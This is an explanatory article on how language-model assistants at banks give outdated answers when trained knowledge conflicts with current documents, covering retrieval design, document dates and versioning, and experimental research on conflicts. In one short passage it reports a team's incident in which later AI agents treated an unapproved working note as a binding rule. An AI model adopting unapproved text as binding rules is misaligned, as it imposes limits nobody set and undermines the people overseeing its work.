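# When a language model's outdated knowledge conflicts with current documents: validation in banks and other regulated financial firms

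## How a model with current documents can still give an outdated answer

Banks, asset managers and insurers use large language models, which are programs that write text in reply to text, to answer questions about documents such as internal policies, product terms, company filings and regulations. A common design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages relevant to a question and places them in the model's input before it answers. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) matches RAG with research search, contract review, policy questions and product information.

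Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) often prevents outdated answers because a firm can update its documents at any time. But the model can also state facts without any document. This trained knowledge, which researchers call parametric knowledge, stops growing when training ends. A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between trained knowledge and a supplied document, or between two supplied documents. In a conflict, the model may give the old fact even though the right document is in its input.

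Model risk management (MRM) is the established set of policies, tests and oversight that banks use to limit harm from models that are wrong or that staff misuse. Its core is validation, a critical check, generally done before a model is first used, of whether the model performs as expected and what its limits are, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

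### Assistants in use at financial firms

Citi (2025) announced that about 166,000 staff in 76 countries would have its generative AI tools, including Citi Assist, which searches the bank's policies and procedures. Wells Fargo has a similar tool that branch tellers use to look up policies and procedures while serving customers. Google Cloud's *Wells Fargo builds an AI-ready banking enterprise with Apigee API Management*, a vendor's account, describes it as "RAG-based".

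The design is less clear in Bank of America's *BofA's New GenAI Assistant Transforms Global Payments Solutions* (2025). The bank's Ask GPS tool answers staff questions about payment products and was "trained" on more than 3,200 internal documents and presentations, including product guides and term sheets. "Trained" could mean that the software retrieves passages when someone asks a question, in which case it can use a new term sheet as soon as the document enters the system. It could also mean that the bank adjusted the model itself, in which case the old terms stay in the model until it is trained again. Hard questions that used to take an employee up to an hour and several calls to product specialists now get an answer almost at once, but those specialists might also have known about recent changes to the terms.

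OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026) describes a prominent product for research over filings. OpenAI shaped it with the investment banks Morgan Stanley and Evercore, and it runs on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI hosts and indexes financial statements and earnings transcripts from data vendors, and banks can also connect their existing subscriptions, such as Bloomberg or FactSet (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services*). Citations link figures to the tables or passages behind them. A banker can use these to confirm that a number is in the source, but they don't show whether a later filing has changed it.

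### Three questions with answers that changed

A compliance officer at a US bank asks an internal assistant which supervisory guidance on model risk applies. For fifteen years the answer was SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued on 4 April 2011. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued a new letter, SR 26-2, which "supersedes and replaces" the old one (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). SR 11-7 is no longer in force, but fifteen years of bank policies, training courses and vendor brochures still cite it. Citing it as current guidance would matter in practice because the two letters differ in scope. SR 11-7 covered every banking organization under Federal Reserve supervision, while the regulators expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to those with more than $30 billion in assets.

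In a fictitious example, a customer asks a bank's chatbot for the interest rate on the bank's savings account. The current rate sheet lists 3.60%, but older sheets and web pages list 4.10%. Nothing about the older rate looks wrong, since it is plausible for a savings account and the bank did once pay it.

An analyst asks for a company's revenue in a past year. The company reported one figure at the time and later restated it, publishing a revised figure for the same period. Both figures appear in genuine filings under the same company name, year and line item. The analyst usually wants the restated figure, but needs the original to reconstruct what investors knew on the day of the first report. The correct answer therefore depends on an as-of date, the cutoff for the information it should reflect, even if the analyst doesn't specify one.

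### Training and the knowledge cutoff

Developers train a language model on a very large collection of text. The model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes. Over many repetitions, the parameters come to encode grammar, style and many facts. The parameters stop changing when training ends, so a bank employee's question doesn't alter them, even if it comes with documents.

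A language model's training cutoff, or knowledge cutoff, is the date at which its training data ends. In *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Anthropic warns that its Claude models may lack information about events after their cutoffs.

Training cutoffs in 2026 fall both before and after the change in guidance. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, more than seven weeks after SR 26-2 came out, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* specifications say its training data ends in January 2026. The model has no information about the new letter unless somebody supplies it. Anthropic now classes the model as "legacy" and will not retire it before June 2027, so a firm with an assistant built on it could still be using it more than a year after the guidance changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* specifications give that model a cutoff of 30 April 2026, thirteen days after the new letter. Anthropic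 lists a June 2026 cutoff for its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2.

Even the newer models, whose training cutoffs fall after the change, may give the outdated answer. They may have seen SR 26-2 during training, but they saw at most a couple of months of writing about it, compared with fifteen years of writing about SR 11-7.

A model's cutoff is also less precise than a single date suggests. Training happens in stages, which can use data of different ages. For example, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of models that write code, the main training data for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra runs to September 2025 and the data for its later training to May 2026. The stated cutoffs in the review range from June 2024 to June 2026, and it found no stated cutoff for the Chinese models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot. Anthropic's specifications distinguish a "reliable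 knowledge cutoff" from a "training data cutoff", though in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* both fall in June 2026.

A model's answer can be wrong when it is asked for its own training cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark that estimates when a model's training data ends, compares the developer's stated cutoff, the model's own answer and the measured date. For Claude Sonnet 4, the developer's date was January 2025, the model's answer was April 2024, and the benchmark found two break points, in February 2023 and December 2024. A plausible explanation for the two points is that the model's knowledge becomes sparser well before it ends. For a DeepSeek model with no published cutoff, the model's answer was September 2023 and the measured date was July 2024. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may report their cutoffs more accurately, but a firm that needs the date should measure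 it.

### One question through a RAG system

In the savings example, long before the customer asks the question, the bank has gathered a corpus, the collection of documents the assistant may draw from, such as rate sheets, account terms and branch procedures. Software extracts the text from each file, using character recognition for scanned pages, and splits it into passages, mostly about a paragraph long. *Bypassing Document Ingestion* (Mansouri, Pilla and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps for financial documents and warns that they often damage tables. A rate sheet is mostly tables, so a split in the wrong place can put a rate in one passage and the date it takes effect in another.

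A second, smaller model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages about similar things. A database called the index stores these lists.

When the question arrives, the same small model turns it into a list of numbers too, and the software looks for the passages whose lists lie closest. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a question $q$ and a passage $d$ it is

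$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert},$$

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and is near 0 when they have little in common. The software keeps the passages with the highest scores, perhaps five or ten. Some systems add a further step that re-sorts them or filters them by labels such as document type or date, but the basic design has no such step.

Next the software combines an instruction to answer from the passages, the passages themselves and the customer's question into one input. The model writes its answer a fragment at a time. Each fragment depends on the whole input and on the model's parameters, which encode the old facts, so RAG cannot rule out an outdated answer. The software cannot turn off trained knowledge while the model answers. Even an instruction to use only the supplied passages is more text in the input, and the model processes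 it with the same parameters.

### Where the old fact enters

The customer who reads "4.10%" cannot tell which of at least three problems caused the error. The old rate may have come from what the model learned in training, from an old rate sheet that nobody removed from the corpus, or from a search that picked the old sheet when the new one was also there. Each problem needs a different repair.

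Trained knowledge is the most likely cause of an outdated answer to the guidance question. Even if the search works and SR 26-2 is in the input, the model was trained on a lot of text in which "model risk guidance" and "SR 11-7" occur together, so it may still answer with SR 11-7. Trained knowledge is a less likely cause in the savings question, because few web pages ever mentioned one bank's savings rate and the model probably learned little about it. Mansouri and colleagues write that wrong answers about finance in general can come from training cutoffs, but also from how rarely specialized financial data appears in the training text. The restated revenue figure falls between these two cases. For a large company, the original number was in headlines on the day of the results, while the revised one may appear only in a later filing.

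An outdated document in the corpus causes a different problem, because the model can follow the firm's instructions exactly and still be wrong. If the only rate sheet in the index is last spring's, which lists 4.10%, an answer of 4.10% would pass a test that checks only whether answers match their sources. Corpora also grow quickly. When Morgan Stanley (2024) launched its research assistant, AskResearchGPT, it reported producing more than 70,000 proprietary reports a year, all of which can become outdated.

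Old documents rarely say that they have been replaced. If a bank saved the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7) to its policy library in January 2026, its copy reads as current guidance, because it was in force at the time. The notice of replacement is in the new letter, so the software can't use that information unless someone adds it to the old file.

*What Broke When We Put AI Into Our Research Process* (Lozovoy, 2026) describes a similar gap first-hand. Lozovoy's team ran AI agents over the filings of about twenty companies for one quarterly cycle and found that the process had to keep track of things the team had barely considered, including "which source governed". In one incident, an agent's two-sentence working note ended up in a governance record. Nobody had approved it as a rule, but nothing marked it as provisional, and later agents treated it as binding.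 This is one team's experience, and the note was unapproved rather than old, but the same mechanism applies to outdated text, because text without a status label takes on the authority of the folder it is stored in.

The search can also return an outdated document, even when the bank has both the old and new rate sheets in its index, with their dates. If the two passages differ only in the date and the rate, and the customer's question contains neither, their embeddings and similarity scores will be almost identical. A trivial difference in wording may then decide which ranks first. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Cosine similarity barely separates the two versions, and without some signal about time the search cannot identify the current one. The same paper cites results for *VersionRAG*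 (2025), a system that tracks document versions, which answered 90% of questions correctly on a test built around versioned documents, against 58% for plain RAG. That is one benchmark, but the gap is large enough to suggest that ordinary search handles versions poorly.

Some firms can get numbers without searching documents. Mansouri and colleagues let a model query a data vendor, LSEG, directly through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software. The model requests an income statement and receives clean figures, with no parsing or splitting. The system reached 69.7% accuracy on the part of a financial question set that dealt with company financials. It did much worse at finding relevant material for the remaining questions, many of which depend on what a particular document says. Querying the vendor looks like the better route for the analyst's revenue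 question, but the model could still receive the wrong version of the figure. The income-statement tool accepts a company name, a period and a scale, but has no setting for "as first reported" or "as restated", so the vendor's database determines which of the two figures the model receives.

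## What counts as the current document, and the kinds of conflict

Researchers classify knowledge conflicts by where the two conflicting facts are located. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) still uses the same division.

A **context-memory conflict** is a disagreement between a supplied document and what the model learned in training. For example, the compliance officer's assistant is given SR 26-2 but learned SR 11-7. Xu and colleagues give two main causes, which are that the world has changed since training or that the document is false. They consider such conflicts inevitable in RAG.

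An **inter-context conflict** is a disagreement between two supplied documents. In the savings example, the search might return both the old rate sheet and the current one, and the model must choose between them using little more than the text in its input.

An **intra-memory conflict** is a contradiction within a model's trained knowledge, and it appears when differently worded questions get different answers. Without any documents, a model might answer "SR 26-2" when someone asks which letter replaced SR 11-7, and "SR 11-7" when someone asks which guidance a bank's validation team should follow. Xu and colleagues trace these conflicts mainly to contradictions in the training text, but also to randomness in how a model picks each fragment of its answer. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) identifies only two notable earlier studies of intra-memory conflict, so researchers know much less about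 it than about other kinds of conflict. In a closed-book test, a validator asks the model a question without documents to find out what it learned in training. A validator who uses only one wording may get only one of the model's two answers.

None of this determines which side of a conflict is right. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, writes that little research has examined when a document should override trained knowledge. Augenstein's group sorts facts into static ones, temporal ones that change over time, and disputable ones that depend on a viewpoint. Rates, rules and reported figures are nearly all temporal, so which side is right usually depends on a date.

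### Four dates on one document

A financial document can be "current" by at least four different dates:

- The **publication date** is the day the issuer released it.
- The **effective date** is the day its rules or terms begin to apply.
- The **period covered** is the span of time its facts describe.
- The **receipt date** is the day it reached the firm's own systems.

A company's annual report for 2025 might come out on 20 February 2026 and reach a bank's index on 24 February. It is the newest source, but it describes a year that is over. The receipt date matters if someone complains about an answer the assistant gave on 23 February. The assistant could not have used a report that arrived a day later, so the bank should check how quickly it loads documents before it examines the model.

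Even official sources can lag behind the law. EUR-Lex, the European Union's law site, lets software request the consolidated version of an act, with amendments merged into the text, for a given date. If no consolidated version exists for that date, the site returns the nearest earlier one.

Legal informatics, which studies how to represent law in software, divides the effective date further. OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021), a standard for encoding legal rules, tracks when a rule comes into force, when it produces its intended effect (efficacy) and when it applies (applicability). Switzerland's data model for federal law, in *Dates*, has separate fields for entry into force and applicability because a law can enter into force early to give organizations time to prepare. It also has separate fields for when a law leaves force and when it stops applying, since either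 can happen first. De Martim (2025), in *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms*, gives the example of a tax statute that is in force in October but applies only to taxable events from the following January. An assistant that stores only one "effective date" for this statute will be wrong in November about either whether it is in force or whether it applies, depending on which date the firm chose.

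### When a fact held and when someone recorded it

Suppose a company reports 2024 revenue of $500 million, then restates it as $470 million nine months later. Many databases would overwrite the old figure. A **bitemporal** record keeps both by storing when a fact held (valid time) separately from when it was in the records (transaction time).

| Revenue | Period in which it held | In the records from | In the records until |
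|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 2024 | 20 February 2025 | 10 November 2025 |
| $470 million | 2024 | 10 November 2025 | no end date |

A query then needs two dates. If a row's fact held from $h_1$ to $h_2$ and the row stood in the records from $r_1$ to $r_2$, it answers a query for the dates $(h, r)$ when

$$h_1 \le h < h_2 \quad\text{and}\quad r_1 \le r < r_2.$$

With $h$ in 2024, the query returns $500 million if $r$ is 1 June 2025, which is the figure investors knew that day, and $470 million if $r$ is today. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) describes a query of this form for legislation, with an "observer" date that defaults to the present.

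Legal researchers worked on this long before language models were connected to policy libraries. Governatori and Rotolo (2010), in *Changing Legal Systems*, separate the timeline inside one version of the law from the timeline along which the law itself changes. In De Martim's approach to maintaining such records, the software derives a version's end date from the event that ended it, so nobody enters the date by hand. Until there is such an event, the version stays open. This would fix the problem with the bank's saved copy of SR 11-7, which contains no notice of its own replacement. The bank would record the release of SR 26-2 once, as an event, and the software would derive the old letter's end date from it.

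The correct answer depends on the question and its as-of date, the date whose facts or rules govern the question. The as-of date can fall on either timeline. It is usually the day the relevant events took place for a dispute about an old contract, but the day the figure stood in the records for a reconstruction of what investors knew. A test question that ends with "as of 1 June 2025" can be ambiguous, so the test writer should decide which timeline the date refers to.

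Users often give no date. Today is a reasonable default, but the facts in a question can imply a different one. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, describe a tenant in Germany who objects by email to an eviction in February 2025. The objection is valid because the law has accepted emailed objections since 1 January 2025. Before then, the tenant would have needed a signed letter. The question doesn't mention legal history, and a model that has learned only the old rule will get it wrong. The date alone can also determine whether a citation is right. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, build test pairs by keeping an answer that cites an old document and changing only the date in the question.

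### Replacement, amendment, update and restatement

A newer document can affect an older one in several ways, and only one of them makes the older document obsolete.

A **replacement** supersedes an older document from a stated date, as SR 26-2 did with SR 11-7. The older document is still the right source for questions about earlier dates, such as whether a 2023 validation met the guidance at the time.

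A **partial amendment** changes some provisions and leaves the rest in force. An amendment to a loan agreement might raise the interest margin in one clause, while the borrower's other promises remain only in the original agreement. An assistant that discards the original as outdated can't answer questions about those promises. Combining the two documents is also difficult. In *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), de Martim notes that an amending law typically contains only the new wording, so software has to apply a chain of changes in the right order to reconstruct the text as it stood on a given day.

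An **update** adds newer information and leaves the older document correct for its own period. For example, a third-quarter report doesn't make the second-quarter report wrong. In the index of internet standards that Shah and colleagues use, however, a standard that "updates" an older one amends part of it. A firm that imports such labels from outside should check what they mean.

A **restatement**, such as the analyst's revised revenue figure, is most like a correction in law. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), a benchmark that sorts relations between legal acts into seven types, uses "corrects" for a later notice that alters a threshold or definition in an earlier faulty text. There is usually little reason to consult the faulty text after a correction, but the original revenue figure remains a true record of what the company told investors.

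The same benchmark includes implicit repeal, in which a later act displaces an earlier one without stating that it does, often through new thresholds or tax brackets. Rate sheets typically work this way. The new sheet lists 3.60% and doesn't mention the old sheet, which listed 4.10%, so a search for words like "replaces" will find nothing.

A document index with a single "superseded by" field can't represent many of these cases correctly. It would mark the loan agreement as no longer in force after its first amendment, and the field has no suitable value for a restated filing.

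### Six hard cases

**A final rule may not be in effect yet.** Suppose a regulator publishes a final rule on customer disclosures in December 2026, effective 1 July 2027. A branch employee who asks in December what to disclose needs the old rule, while a project manager rewriting the forms for next summer needs the new one. They may ask on the same day in almost the same words, so the assistant should either ask which date matters or give both rules with their dates.

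Suppose a bank loads a rate sheet this afternoon that lists 3.40% and takes effect tomorrow. The correct answer for a customer who asks about today's rate is still 3.60%, but that answer would mislead a customer who plans to open an account next week.

A firm's library may contain **a rule that a court has stayed or vacated**. A stay suspends a rule while a case continues, and vacatur sets it aside. Neither changes the rule's text, so the library's copy looks the same. De Martim argues that a search system should return any recorded suspension or invalidation with the text, because the text alone can look applicable when it isn't. The assistant must then find the rule that governs instead, often the one that the challenged rule replaced.

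Court decisions can also change which rule applied in the past. Legal theory distinguishes abrogation, which usually ends a rule only from that point on, from annulment, which removes its effects from the beginning. If a court annuls a 2025 rule in 2026, records from before and after the ruling will differ on which rule applied in 2025. A lawyer should determine how far back a particular ruling reaches, and the assistant should report the ruling without guessing its reach.

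According to *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), the version of a law that applies generally depends on when the legally relevant events took place. As an exception, newer provisions can apply retroactively to fill a gap or better protect someone's rights. The hard part is identifying the relevant event. A complaint that arrives in December 2026 about a loan made in 2019 could concern both the original disclosures and a late fee from 2022, while the bank's handling of the complaint falls under its current procedures. Each of these may have its own version of the rules, so one as-of date for the whole conversation isn't enough. *LexKairos* (2026), a benchmark on time in law, includes a task in which a model is given a statute and a date and must identify the version in force. A model that does this perfectly could still get the complaint wrong if it has to choose the date itself and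 chooses the wrong one.

**An annual report and its amended version.** US companies amend an annual report, Form 10-K, by filing a Form 10-K/A. Some amendments contain revised financial statements, while others only supply a missing section, such as executive pay, and contain no revenue figure. An analyst who wants revenue therefore needs the latest filing that reports it, which may be the original.

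A conflict can also arise in a historical analysis when the model's training text includes later events. Suppose a credit team wants to know whether a borrower looked sound in early 2023, using only documents from that time. The borrower defaulted in 2024, and the training text covers the default. The model's trained knowledge is then newer than the documents, and it biases the answer.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) measured this problem in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*. They asked three models to forecast events that had happened before the models' training cutoffs, and told them to reason as of an earlier date. They split each explanation into single claims, weighted each claim by its influence on the forecast, and calculated the share of that influence that came from later information. The share was 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. A date-restricted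 web search raised the shares to 13.1%, 8.9% and 4.7%, partly because web pages have unreliable dates and later edits. Even a low average share matters, because the credit team's analysis would be worthless if the model used one later fact, the default.

### Two simple policies

A firm could try using a single instruction instead, such as "always trust the document", meaning that the model should follow supplied passages over its trained knowledge, or "always use the newest document". Either instruction gives the right answer to the compliance officer's question if SR 26-2 is in the input and the officer is asking about today. Both work less well in harder cases.

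| Case | Always trust the document | Always use the newest document |
|---|---|---|
| Final rule not yet effective | No answer if both rules are in the input | Wrong for today, right for planning |
| Rate sheet for tomorrow | No answer if both sheets are in the input | Wrong today |
| Stayed or vacated rule | Wrong if the court order is missing | Finds the order at best, and misses the older rule that governs again |
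| Loan made in 2019 | Wrong if the corpus has only today's rules | Wrong wherever the rules have changed |
| Amended annual report | No answer if both filings are in the input | Wrong if the amendment omits the figure, or if the question is what investors knew |
| Historical analysis | Right, if all the documents are from the time | Wrong |

A policy of "always trust the document" addresses only context-memory conflicts, so it doesn't help when two documents disagree. It can also make a newer model's answers worse. If a bank's library contains only SR 11-7, a model with a June 2026 training cutoff may have learned about SR 26-2 but would have to suppress the right answer under the policy. A decent argument for the policy is that when an answer follows an outdated document, the bank can find and fix the file, whereas an answer from trained knowledge has no file to fix. A sensible compromise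 is for the model to answer from the document and flag any conflict with its trained knowledge.

"Always use the newest document" is also a weak rule because "newest" is ambiguous. If a bank scans its 2019 loan files this week, they become the newest documents in the index by receipt date. Sorting by publication date avoids that error but fails for every question about the past. Prior and colleagues use the term "recency bias" for a model's preference for newer provisions even where an older version governs, and this rule would require the model to act on that preference.

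A better rule is to use the document in force on the as-of date, together with any amendments that had taken effect by then. For questions about what people knew at the time, the assistant should also exclude anything recorded after that date. This rule needs information that most document files lack, including effective dates, links between versions and the status of court cases. Filtering by date is only as reliable as those records, and Shah and colleagues warn that amendment records are seldom complete. If a link between versions is missing, a superseded document appears to be in force.

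## How a model weighs its trained knowledge against a document

Even if a bank's records are perfect and the search finds the document in force on the as-of date, the model may still give the old answer. Its answer comes from a single set of scores that both the document and its trained knowledge influence, with no separate step that compares the two and chooses between them.

### Scores and margins

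At each step, the model calculates a score for every fragment of text it could write next, such as a word or a few digits. A standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If fragment $i$ has the score $s_i$, its probability is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The software then takes the most probable fragment or, in many products, draws one at random according to the probabilities.

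To see what a document contributes, a researcher can run the same question twice, once without the document and once with it. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, describe conflicts in terms of such paired runs. Let $o$ be the old answer, $n$ the new one, $q$ the question and $D$ the document. The margin is the old answer's lead over the new one:

$$m_0=s(o\mid q)-s(n\mid q),\qquad m_D=s(o\mid q,D)-s(n\mid q,D).$$

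The closed-book margin $m_0$ reflects trained knowledge alone, and the with-document margin $m_D$ reflects both trained knowledge and the document. A positive margin $m$ means the model favors the old answer, by odds of $e^m$ to 1.

Suppose the compliance officer asks which guidance on model risk applies. The scores below are invented, and the last column is calculated from these two answers only.

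| Input | Score of SR 11-7 | Score of SR 26-2 | Margin | Probability of SR 11-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 98% |
| With a short passage from SR 26-2 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 73% |
| With a passage that also states that SR 11-7 is superseded | 7.0 | 9.0 | −2.0 | 12% |

The short passage cuts the odds in favor of the old answer from about 55 to 1 to less than 3 to 1, but the old answer is still more likely. With the fuller passage, the new answer becomes more likely, though a system that samples its answers would still cite SR 11-7 about one time in eight. A validator who asks the question only once could easily miss the outdated citation.

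Mohsin and colleagues write that the sign of $m_0-m_D$ determines which source prevails. That can't be right in general, because the difference is positive in both rows with a document (3 and 6), yet the old answer leads in one of them. The difference measures how far the document moved the scores, but the answer depends on $m_D$, where the scores ended up. They also observe that small changes in the passages or their order can flip the answer, which makes sense because a small change in the scores is enough when $m_D$ is close to zero.

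Real answers usually have several fragments, and every extra fragment lowers an answer's total probability. Researchers therefore often divide the logarithm of the probability by the answer's length. *ReCon* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models on conflicts, uses this measure to compare the correct answer with the model's wrong one and help choose which failed attempts to work on. Some controls change the scores directly while the model writes. Most experiments on conflicts only count answers, which requires no access to the scores.

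### What the early experiments found

The experiment that set the terms of the debate is by Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took questions that a model answered correctly from a passage, then replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another name, date or number. In one example, a passage about the First World War stated that the United States had declared war on Taiwan, and the model still answered "Germany". Their main measure, the memorization ratio, is

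$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers that kept the original fact and $p_s$ the share that used the substitute.

This study reports no average rate at which models ignored the document, though later literature sometimes summarizes it as about 47%. A model trained on one question set gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and a model trained on news questions up to 75%. For the first model, the memorization ratio was 29.5% on questions it had seen in training and 1.5% on new questions with unfamiliar answers. The ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion parameters) on familiar material.

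These models were small by today's standards, and Longpre and colleagues had trained them specifically to answer questions from passages. Two of their other results are more likely to hold for newer models. Models trained with less relevant passages relied more on memory, and adding altered passages to the training data cut the ratio from 29.5% to 2.6%. How much a model relies on its input therefore depends partly on its training, so a vendor can change it from one version to the next.

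Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that word-swapped passages were too incoherent to be convincing. For example, a passage that calls London the capital of the USA but places the Washington Monument there still hints at the original answer, Washington. They first asked eight models questions without documents, and kept only the answers that stayed the same when the model was given its own supporting explanation. They then had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a different answer. Models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 often kept their trained answers when given word-swapped passages, but mostly switched when given fluent ones. This is good evidence that coherence matters, because the same models were tested on both kinds of passage.

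The often-quoted figure of 96% is accurate for how often ChatGPT followed the passages over its trained knowledge on one question set, when it saw only two passages, both contradicting its trained answer. The other seven models ranged from 84% to 98% on that set. On a second set, which required several steps of reasoning, one small model kept its trained answer 45% of the time.

The results changed a lot when the input also contained a passage that agreed with the model's trained knowledge. The table gives the memorization ratio on the first question set.

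| Passages in the input | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two contrary | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| Two contrary, one agreeing | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| One contrary, one agreeing | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| One contrary, two agreeing | 86.2% | 91.0% |

GPT-4 returned to its trained answer half the time even when only one passage supported that answer and two contradicted it. Its ratio reached about 80% for the most popular subjects. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found a similar pattern in older models that read many passages at once. These models kept the original answer in 2–15% of cases after the researchers altered every passage, and they leaned towards it when the researchers altered only some.

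When Xie and colleagues cut the passage that contradicted ChatGPT's trained knowledge down to a bare answer, the model's use of it fell from 56.7% to 18.8%. Shortening the passage that agreed with that knowledge in the same way made almost no difference.

### Confidence and distance

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) studied how confident a model is without the document and how far the document's value is from the model's own. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and recent news, and altered the answer in each document by set amounts. In three of the six subject areas, they multiplied the numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the answer it produced without the document.

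Models followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answers or when the document's value was further from theirs. In one example, GPT-4o gave a drug's maximum daily dose as 20 mg when it had no document. The correct figure was 30 mg. It followed documents that listed 30 mg or 45 mg, but answered 20 mg when the document listed 3 mg or 300 mg.

The paper reports as its headline result that models adopt wrong content from a document over 60% of the time, even when they knew the right answer. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 did so, but Claude Opus adopted it 31% of the time. A bank using a model with outdated knowledge is closer to the opposite case, in which the document is right and the model's trained answer is wrong. In that case, the six models followed the document 79–90% of the time and kept their own answer 4–7% of the time. Most of the remaining answers matched neither.

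### How the task changes the effect

Nearly all of this work asked models to answer from a passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied the task while keeping the conflicting facts the same. Some tasks required only copying a sentence, while others required an answer based on the document alone, trained knowledge alone, or both. They tested five small open models and GPT-5.2.

Conflicts had little effect on accuracy in copying but reduced it on all the other tasks. When the task required only trained knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with a supporting passage and 33.7% with a plausible contrary one. It scored 71.8% with an implausible contrary passage, so implausible claims misled it much less often than plausible ones.

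The document-only task is the one most like a bank assistant's. GPT-5.2 was told to rely only on the passage, but it scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its trained knowledge than when the two agreed. Repeating the passage helped about as much as, or more than, adding an explanation of the contradiction. This is slightly worrying for a document library, where the most repeated text may be an old policy saved in several copies.

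### Does "Three Regimes" explain the disagreement?

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that earlier studies disagree because they examined three different situations. In the first, the model sees one document, and the document's quality matters most. In the second, the model could also give its trained answer, and how well it knows the fact matters most. In the third, the instruction determines which source should take priority.

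The paper tests this on 450 questions with five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With one contrary sentence in the input, GPT-5.5 followed it 98.4% of the time and Claude 99.1%. When the conversation already contained the model's own earlier answer, the rates fell to 84.0% and 85.1%. They fell further for well-known subjects, to about 71% for both models. (The paper's discussion gives 94.6% for GPT-5.5 on well-known facts, but its results table shows that this is the figure for obscure ones.)

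Instructions had the largest effect on whether a model followed the document. All five models followed it 100% of the time on a subset of 100 questions when told to use only the document. GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71% when told to use their own knowledge.

The framework predicts some things, but it explains less of the old disagreement than Jeripity Venkata claims. The main dispute is between Longpre, who found that models stick to their trained knowledge, and Xie, who found that they accept the document. Jeripity Venkata places both studies in the first situation, so the three-way division can't explain why their results differ. The paper instead attributes the difference to the coherence of the passages, an explanation Xie and colleagues had already proposed and tested. The 2026 experiments didn't vary coherence, as the paper acknowledges. Another of its four contradictions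 is that models accept a document when it is the only source but stick to their trained knowledge when there are several. The paper cites Augenstein for this contradiction, but the reference leads to Xie's paper, which reported both findings together.

The drop after an earlier answer is a real experimental result, since the questions and contrary sentences stayed the same. Its cause is less certain, because the second message also told the model that a "new source disagrees", which the single-document test did not. When the experimenter only told the models what they had previously answered, GPT-5.5 hardly changed, and the paper suggests that this test may belong to the first situation. If researchers can reassign a test after seeing its result, the framework becomes hard to disprove. Llama 4 Maverick doesn't fit well either, because it resisted documents that contradicted well-known facts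 even in the single-document test, where the framework predicts no such pattern.

The framework does not resolve a disagreement between two test results. GPT-5.5 followed the document every time under a document-only instruction, while GPT-5.2 lost 31 points in Sun and colleagues' version of the task. The newer model may simply be better, but the tests also differed in difficulty. The GPT-5.5 test used a single sentence that stated the answer, while Sun and colleagues used whole passages, some of them absurd, from which the model had to work out an answer. Bank documents are more like the passages, so the 100% figure is probably too optimistic for them.

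### Facts that change over time

Augenstein reports that, in her group's tests, documents influenced models' answers less on facts that change regularly than on facts that never change. Whether a fact changes regularly predicted a model's resistance to the document better than the popularity of the fact's subject did.

Jeripity Venkata looked for the same effect and found none. Popularity predicted resistance, but the number of edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, did not. The two results may be compatible, because Jeripity Venkata's questions were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film, and frequent edits to those entries rarely mean that the answer has changed. Rates and rules are more like the changing facts in Augenstein's tests.

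But her result doesn't necessarily mean that models give more outdated answers about changing facts. Her group measured how far a document shifted the model's probabilities, which is closer to $m_0-m_D$ than to $m_D$. A model that has seen many past values of a rate may have only a small preference for any of them. If $m_0$ is 1, a shift of 1.5 produces the new answer, whereas for a famous fact with an $m_0$ of 4, the model would keep its old answer even after a shift of 3. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and a test on changing facts that recorded both margins could settle it.

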